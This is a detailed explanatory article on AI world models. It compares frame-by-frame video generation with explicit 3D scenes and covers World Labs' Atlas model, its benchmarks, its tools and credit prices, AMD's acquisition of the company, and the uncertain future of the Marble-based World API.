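One problem with generating video frame by frame is that playing and editing become the same kind of input. In a game engine, kicking a ball runs the physics simulation, while deleting a wall changes the scene file. In a frame-by-frame model, both are requests that affect the next frame, so a hard kick might also remove part of the wall. That would ruin a test of whether a robot can damage a wall, though it hardly matters in a dream sequence.

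Repeatability is another reason to return a 3D scene. An engineer whose simulated robot drops a cup wants to rerun the same moment with a stronger grip and everything else unchanged. World Labs argues that a combined model weakens the guarantee that this will work. That is slightly too strong if it means exact replay, since a neural network can often repeat its output when given the same inputs and random seed. Changing one thing without disturbing the rest is harder.

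The strongest argument for returning a 3D scene is that several people can share it. Two players in the same room need views that agree, and a game can provide them by rendering the same scene file from each player's position. *Starspeed* already does this with Marble worlds. A frame-by-frame model has to keep separate video streams consistent, or one player may see an open door where the other sees a closed one.

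The sorting-program analogy fits World Labs' general argument better than it fits the World API, because a Marble world, unlike a sorting program, contains no rules. World Labs also says explicit 3D matches how people think, in relationships such as "the chair is under the table", but Marble returns a single mass of splats with no separate chair. Genie 4 may let a user ask for the chair to move and see a plausible result within two seconds. The World API has no endpoint for such requests, and James C. Kane's experience with *The Shadow of the Czar* shows how tedious editing splats by hand can be.

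World Labs had a commercial reason to favour exportable scenes, but in its essay the company calls the frame-by-frame approach "a compelling research direction". It predicts mixed systems, in which learned models generate the world and conventional software handles the parts "where 'rules matter'".

### Renderers, simulators and planners

Three months later, Li and her team generalized the argument in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The paper begins with a loop familiar from robotics, in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent sees part of the new state and acts again. The state includes every object's position, speed and other properties, most of which the agent never sees.

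World Labs sorts world models by which part of this loop they output:

| Kind | Output | Example | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Pictures | Genie 3, RTFM | Looking right |
| Simulator | The state of the world | Physics engines | Correct geometry and physics |
| Planner | Actions | Robot control models | Choosing what to do next |

Li says a renderer shows "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look flawless from a drone but fail when someone tries to drive through it. Li considers simulators the most important of the three because a program can use an accurate state to compute both pictures and the consequences of actions.

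She calls Marble World Labs' "first move into this territory", which is fair if it means only a first step, since her definition of a simulator also includes physics and dynamics, which a Marble room lacks. Genie's pictures respond to actions, although nobody can inspect the state behind them. Each has a part of simulation that the other lacks, so calling Genie only a renderer makes Marble look further ahead than it is.

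Li says 3D data with physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. She adds that generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that cut through each other, which produces nonsensical physics. Simulating solid objects, cloth and fluids together also still takes a great deal of computation. She expects the three kinds of model to eventually merge into one.

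### The case for learning from video

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks researchers should rely much less on hand-designed representations. In an article quoted in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026), he predicts that "computer vision as we know it is about to go away". Researchers train separate systems to track points, label objects and reconstruct 3D shapes. He argues world models skip these intermediate steps and solve a much more general problem directly.

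Sitzmann told Woods that writing a conventional simulator is "incredibly complicated and realistically, it just doesn't work". A programmer who wants a dog to splash through a stream has to model the water, the wet fur, the mud and the dog's decisions, and how they affect each other. A video model can learn something about all of these from recordings of dogs in streams. Sitzmann sees such models as the first glimpse of "a universal simulator that understands how physics works just by looking at data".

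He cites *Oasis*, a version of *Minecraft* that runs inside a video model, as an early example. The startup Decart built it using a training method from Sitzmann's group that keeps generated video from decaying into noise. "No one wrote a single line of code for this world," he says. The model starts from a single frame and generates what would happen next.

Sitzmann's argument draws on the "bitter lesson", which holds that simple methods able to use more data and computing power tend to beat methods based on human design. World Labs agrees with this more than its later essays suggest. Its RTFM announcement called the company a strong believer in the bitter lesson and said that traditional 3D methods "do not trivially scale to more data and compute". Believing in the bitter lesson is compatible with returning a 3D scene if a large learned model generates the scene, but that model still needs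 training data. The blogger knightnemo expects video to win in general because video data is so plentiful, but expects 3D to remain dominant for robots that touch things.

Evidence from robotics partly supports Sitzmann. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the simulator badly overestimated how often robots could fold new cloth, a material that is hard to simulate with written rules. But they didn't test a learned video model on the same task, so their results don't show that one would do better.

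Sitzmann also acknowledges that video has weaknesses. One is its lack of memory, which he calls "the goldfish problem". For example, a *Minecraft* player looks away from a mountain and turns back to find that it has changed shape or disappeared. Another is that "pixels don't control a robot". His group has tried generating a video of a hand picking up a mug, tracking the hand and having a robot copy its path, but he considers this only a first step.

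The two designs already overlap. HY-World 2.0 generates pictures and uses them to build a stored scene. Gradient Flow's *The World Model Minefield* predicts the reverse combination, in which software keeps a rough, structured scene and a learned model draws the detailed pictures. World Labs has moved in this direction with its newer model, Atlas. Its *Research & Insights* page lists Frameboy, the real-time version of Atlas, under November 5, 2026.

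### What evidence would favour either side?

A good test for frame-by-frame models would be whether they can remember a scene while also updating it. A user puts a cup on the table, lights the fire, explores the rest of the house for half an hour and comes back. The cup should still be there and the fire should have burned down. If a model could do this reliably, without each minute needing more compute than the last, World Labs' argument from persistence would be much weaker. RTFM would keep the cup in place only if someone had put it there before the session began, and a Genie 4 session would end long before the user returned.

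Settling the argument about physics requires real-world measurements. Researchers could push a box or drop a towel 100 times and compare where it ends up with the predictions of a learned video model and a conventional simulator. Better predictions from the video model, especially for towels and liquids, would support Sitzmann's view. Convincing-looking videos wouldn't be enough, because viewers are bad at judging whether a towel landed ten centimetres off. For robotics, a more useful test would be to train the same policy once in the video model and once in the simulator, then compare the results on one real robot.

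The strongest support for World Labs' 3D approach would be generated scenes with working parts, such as drawers that open and chairs that a robot can lift, without a developer having to replace the generated objects. Steady improvement in these scenes as the company adds training data would also help. If 3D generators keep producing rooms whose objects can't move while video models gain longer memories, the scarcity of 3D data will look like a lasting disadvantage.

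Price will also matter. If people visit a Marble world for a total of 1,000 minutes, generating it costs about a tenth of a cent per minute. Genie 4 would have to become about 4,800 times cheaper to match that, which would take roughly 12 years if its price halved every year. But it may not need to get nearly that cheap, because a game studio might pay a few cents a minute for a world that moves by itself if the alternative is paying programmers to make a still one move.

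## What is Atlas, and does it replace the Marble-based API?

Atlas is a World Labs model that generates pictures, video and 3D scenes as seen from chosen camera positions. It can output Gaussian splats, so it could do much of what Marble does. The World API still seems to be running, but how long it will last isn't settled.

### How Atlas makes a picture

Marble turns the user's input into a panorama and then into a world, while Atlas can get from input to world in many different ways. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", which the company trained from scratch.

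"Multimodal" means that Atlas handles several kinds of data: text, images, camera poses and depth maps, which record the distance to each pixel. It treats a video as a sequence of images. Every image and depth map comes with a pose, which places it in 3D space. World Labs calls the collection of these images and depth maps the spatial context.

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, and each new element depends on the earlier ones. Language models do this with pieces of words, but in Atlas an element can be a whole picture. Suppose the interior-design app has two photos of a living room and wants to show the view from the window:

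1. The app supplies the fireplace photo and its pose.
2. It supplies the sofa photo and its pose.
3. It adds a new pose, beside the window.
4. Atlas generates the picture that a camera there would take.
5. For the next pose, Atlas uses both photos and the picture it has just made.

Other tasks only need a different sequence. Panorama generation uses text followed by a panorama, and depth estimation uses a photo followed by a depth map.

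Atlas makes each picture by diffusion, as Tencent's HY-Pano does. It uses a kind called rectified flow, which aims to go from noise to picture in a straight line. In the standard form of the method, the half-finished picture at time t is

x_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture, where t runs from 0 to 1

and the model learns to predict the direction of travel:

v = picture − noise

If one number in the picture starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8, v is 1.2 and the number is 0.2 halfway along. Following v for the other half of the path gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, so a perfect prediction would finish the picture in one jump. Early on, though, the noise could still become many different pictures, so the prediction is a blurry average and the model does better with several small steps. Fewer steps are faster but give a rougher picture.

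A transformer is a type of neural network in which each part of the input can draw on the other parts. Language models also use transformers, so World Labs can borrow methods that make those models faster. One is to store the intermediate results for photos the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat that work for every new view.

World Labs says Atlas gained new abilities each time the company trained a larger version, but gives no measurements of this. It also doesn't give the model's size or describe its training data beyond calling the data large and diverse. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, the company published no paper, model card or code with its announcement. World Labs has explained even less about Marble's second stage.

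### Inventing a place or copying one

How much Atlas invents depends on what is in the spatial context. If a designer places two unrelated pictures some distance apart, Atlas will generate a hallway or doorway that connects them. It invents less when the context contains more photos of the same place.

World Labs demonstrates this with an aerial view of a house and garden. Given one photo taken from the ground, Atlas reproduced the garden and invented the rest. It corrected the cottage beside the garden when given a second photo, and the main house when given a third. In another example, Atlas used between two and 25 ground-level photos of Stanford University's Main Quad to generate flights high above the campus. World Labs says that two or three images typically give a faithful result and that Atlas can use more than a hundred.

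Atlas keeps the photos separate, which could help with Marble's reported tendency to disregard photos of real rooms. AMAP blamed that tendency on merging the photos into one panorama. But World Labs chose its own examples, so the fairest test would be to give both models the same photos of a room that someone has measured.

Atlas can also handle moving scenes, whereas people and objects have to keep still in a video for Marble. World Labs' engineers filmed action with three to five phones and small cameras, then used Atlas to freeze the moment and view it from angles no camera had filmed. The model produced a one-minute video at 1440p from a few reference images and a hand-designed camera path.

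For robotics, World Labs reconstructed two large places, each from 24 frames of phone video. Atlas then generated the colour and depth images that a robot's sensors would record along different routes. World Labs also shows simulations with moving objects, but says only that Atlas "aids" in building them, so other software, perhaps from SceniX, may supply some of the physics. The post gives no success rates for a real robot.

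### From depth maps to splats

A video is enough for a film director, but a game needs a scene that its own software can draw. To make one from a single photo, Atlas generates views from other positions and estimates a depth map for each. Every pixel can then become a point in space. With a camera whose focal length is f pixels, a pixel that is u pixels right of the centre and v below it, at depth z, belongs at

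X = u × z / f, Y = v × z / f, Z = z

If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a point that appears 500 pixels to the right of the image's centre at a depth of three metres is 1.5 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. The software then uses the camera's pose to convert the point from the camera's coordinates to the room's.

Doing this for every pixel in every view produces a point cloud, a large set of coloured points with empty space between them. The depth maps have to agree with one another. If one places a wall at 3 metres and another places the same wall at 3.15, the point cloud will show two walls 15 centimetres apart.

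Atlas fills the remaining gaps and turns the points into splats. World Labs says Marble uses the same representation, so existing software for displaying Marble's worlds should need little change. The post doesn't say how long a scene takes to make or how many splats it contains.

### How well did Atlas do in World Labs' tests?

World Labs measured 3D reconstruction on seven public datasets. Each model received several images with their camera poses and had to predict a 3D point for every pixel. The score is an average relative error, as in depth tests, but the error is usually measured in all three dimensions, as the distance between the predicted and true points divided by the true point's distance from the camera.

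World Labs compared Atlas with five recent models that specialise in this task. The table converts its scores to percentages:

| Dataset | What it mostly shows | Atlas | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects on a table | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | Buildings and outdoor places | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI | Streets seen from a car | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 0.65% | 1.05% |
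| 7-Scenes | Small rooms and offices | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples | Vehicles, statues and buildings | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet | Rooms | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| Average | | 2.53% | 2.87% |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, although its lead on KITTI is negligible. The 2.87 per cent figure is the average error of the best single rival. Choosing the best rival for each dataset would give an average of 2.67 per cent, which is still higher than Atlas's.

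The lead is small in practice. For a wall three metres away, an error of 2.53 per cent is about 7.6 centimetres, and an error of 2.87 per cent is about 8.6 centimetres. The result is impressive because Atlas also generates images and video, while its rivals only do reconstruction.

World Labs ran all the tests itself, including those of the other models. Every model therefore faced the same conditions, but the company had an interest in the outcome. Without a list of Atlas's training data, outsiders can't check whether it included scenes from these datasets. The other models might have trained on some of those scenes too.

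For the interior-design app, the scores are of little use in judging rooms made from one photo. The test counts only surfaces visible in the input images, so an invented wall doesn't affect the score. The test also supplies the camera poses, which ordinary phone photos lack. If those poses are in metres, the distances between the cameras reveal the size of the room.

In a second test, outside raters watched pairs of videos and judged which followed the intended camera path better. They chose Atlas 75 per cent of the time against MiniMax H3, 81 per cent against Gemini Omni Flash, 86 per cent against Happy Horse 1.1, 93 per cent against FLUX 3 and 94 per cent against Seedance 2.5. Atlas's advantage grew when the path combined several movements.

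However, Atlas received that path as exact camera positions, while the other models got a description in words, such as "pan" or "crane". World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped them. The result is good evidence that a film-maker who wants a particular shot should prefer a model that accepts camera positions. It doesn't show which model's videos look better, because the raters weren't judging that.

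### What World Labs released on November 12

The public release consisted of a developer API and a web app with four tools. World Labs says the API brings Atlas into other companies' applications and existing programs, including the 3D editor Blender.

| Tool | What the user supplies | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Viewfinder | Photos or generated pictures | New views, video or splats |
| Chisel | Pictures, documents, web addresses or 3D models | A rough 3D layout, then finished pictures or splats |
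| Relight | A splat scene | The same scene with new lighting and shadows |
| Splat to mesh | A splat scene | A textured mesh in GLB format |

Viewfinder is the closest to the World API. It accepts up to 64 inputs, compared with at most eight images for a Marble world, and exports splats as PLY or SPZ. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, says that photos of the same place should overlap, probably because software usually works out where each photo was taken by finding the same objects in several of them.

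Chisel is for people who like how a generated room looks but need to change its layout, for example by moving the sofa nearer the window. An AI agent follows typed instructions to build the layout from plain shapes, and Atlas then adds materials and light. In World Labs' demonstration, a developer changes the visual style without moving the walls. This seems to give much firmer control than the World API's depth panorama.

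ifanr tried Chisel with a childlike drawing of houses, a tree, a winding path and a smiling sun. The tool first generated a reference picture. Its agent then built the houses, cut doors and windows, added signs and chose camera positions. It also looked for parts that were floating or passing through each other and repaired them. At the end it offered several combinations of weather, mood and time of day, and the user could still ask for additions such as a late-night food stall.

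ifanr's account is favourable but gives few measurements, and it doesn't compare the result with Marble's. It quotes Martin Casado, whose firm has invested in World Labs, as calling Atlas the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off.

Access may depend on where the user lives. Signing up requires a phone number, and ifanr used a Chinese one successfully but advises readers to select the United States or Canada as their region. Developers elsewhere should check whether the service is officially available before building on it.

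### What Atlas credits buy

New users get 10,000 free Atlas credits. These are the prices that ifanr found:

| Item | Atlas credits | Number that 10,000 credits buy |
|---|---|---|
| One Viewfinder frame | 50 | 200 |
| One set of Chisel pictures | 160 | 62 |
| One complete splat scene | 5,000 | 2 |
| One million tokens of output from Chisel's agent | 10,000 | 1 |

A Chisel set includes every camera position in the scene, so it costs less than separate Viewfinder frames if the scene has at least four positions. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, costs extra, and a user who keeps asking for changes could spend more on the layout than on the pictures.

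Video could use up the free credits quickly. If Viewfinder charges 50 credits for each frame of a video, ten seconds at 24 frames a second would cost 12,000 credits. ifanr reports that video and rendering use the most credits but doesn't give a price for a whole clip.

ifanr gives no dollar price for an Atlas credit either, so there is no sound way to compare a 5,000-credit scene with a Marble world at $1.264. It is tempting to divide by 1,250, the number of World API credits in a dollar, and get $4. But World Labs has sold separate kinds of credit before, and nothing in the reported prices shows that the two are worth the same. The agent offers one indirect clue. Unless World Labs sells Google's tokens at a loss, 10,000 Atlas credits must be worth at least what it pays Google for a million of them.

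### Exploring Atlas in real time

A week before the public release, World Labs posted an online free-roaming demo of a faster version of Atlas. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) explains that cloud processors generate the frames and stream them to a browser at up to 15 a second while the user steers the camera. Genie 4's predecessor and Odyssey-2 Pro both run at more than 20 frames a second, but without Atlas's precise camera control.

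Frameboy builds on the idea behind RTFM, the company's 2025 preview. RTFM mainly filled in views between existing pictures, whereas Atlas can start from one picture or a caption. For each scene made from a single picture, Atlas first generated views from several other positions. Frameboy keeps these views in its spatial context and uses them as references while the user explores, so the appearance of the far end of a room is set before the user walks there.

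The live view mainly helps people who are still designing a scene. Because they see the result at once instead of waiting minutes for each video, they can try ideas and drop the bad ones rather than plan every camera movement carefully. World Labs therefore added the same live view to Viewfinder, where users can explore their own scenes. Frameboy offers only scenes that the company selected.

World Labs acknowledges that Frameboy needs a powerful processor in the cloud and "is not cheap compared to local rendering methods". Generating video frame by frame commonly has this drawback, which gives World Labs a reason to keep offering splats. The interior-design app could use the live view while a customer chooses a room, then make splats of the final choice for the customer's phone to draw.

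### AMD buys the company

On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, nearly seven times what the start-up had raised in its two announced funding rounds. EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reports that AMD announced the deal's completion on November 16, four days after the Atlas release.

AMD was already an investor in World Labs, and in 2025 the two companies began working together on training and running models on AMD's processors. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) explains that AMD expects the purchase to help it design chips for new uses of AI and compete with Nvidia. Nvidia had also invested in World Labs, so it may now own shares in AMD.

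Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su. She continues to lead the World Labs team with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall. Li argued for the sale on the grounds that AI without a focused hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency" and scale. Frameboy, for example, needs an expensive processor for every user.

AMD and World Labs have said far more about research than about products. According to Evertiq, the World Labs team will continue its work on foundational models, and what it learns will influence AMD's future hardware, software and systems. That suggests AMD bought World Labs mainly for its researchers. If so, income from worlds priced at $1.264 each won't matter much to a company that has just spent $8.2 billion, so AMD could easily keep the World API running or close it.

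In its statement about the agreement, World Labs promised to work with AMD on "widely accessible open models". Anyone can usually download an open model and run it on their own computers. A downloadable Marble would end the dependence on World Labs' servers, but the statement doesn't mention Marble or Atlas or give a date.

### Does the World API still work?

Atlas does not appear to have replaced the Marble-based API. The best evidence is that World Labs still had prices for Marble worlds in force in late November, two weeks after the Atlas release. The company also said in September that Atlas "will power future versions of Marble", which suggests it planned to keep Marble.

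The World Labs website, however, suggests that Atlas is replacing the Marble-based API. In late September, the site's API link still led to the World Labs Platform, the site for World API customers. By mid-November, World Labs had redirected the link to the Atlas developer pages and renamed the "Marble Labs" section "Resources". The home page still has the line "Build the future with Marble", but the link beneath it leads to Atlas.

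A new link on the home page doesn't shut down the Marble-based API, because programs contact the API's address directly. Neither the home page nor the AMD statement gives an end date for the Marble endpoints or explains what would happen to existing keys, unused credits or stored worlds.

World Labs could offer an Atlas-powered Marble through the existing API, in which case a developer might only have to change the `model` field. It could instead move everyone to the Atlas API. Developers would then have more to change, because a program written for `worlds:generate` expects one request to return splats, a panorama and a collider mesh, while in the Atlas web app making a mesh is a separate step.

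A developer who already uses the World API can prepare for either outcome fairly cheaply:

- Request the credit balance regularly, which shows whether the key still works without paying for a world.
- Buy credits in small amounts, because a large balance might not transfer to Atlas.
- Download the splats, panorama and collider mesh of every world that matters, within the Terms' limits on storing API responses.
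- Save each world's `metric_scale_factor` and `ground_plane_offset` as well, or someone will have to resize the room by eye.
- Keep the code that requests worlds separate from the rest of the app, so that replacing it affects only one place.

The choice for a new project depends mostly on the input. The World API is still the easier option for an app that turns one photo or a sentence into a complete room, because its price is known and one request returns everything the app needs. Atlas looks more promising for copying a real place from dozens of photos, or for a layout whose walls must stay in place. A business that expects to depend on either one for years should first ask World Labs for a written commitment.
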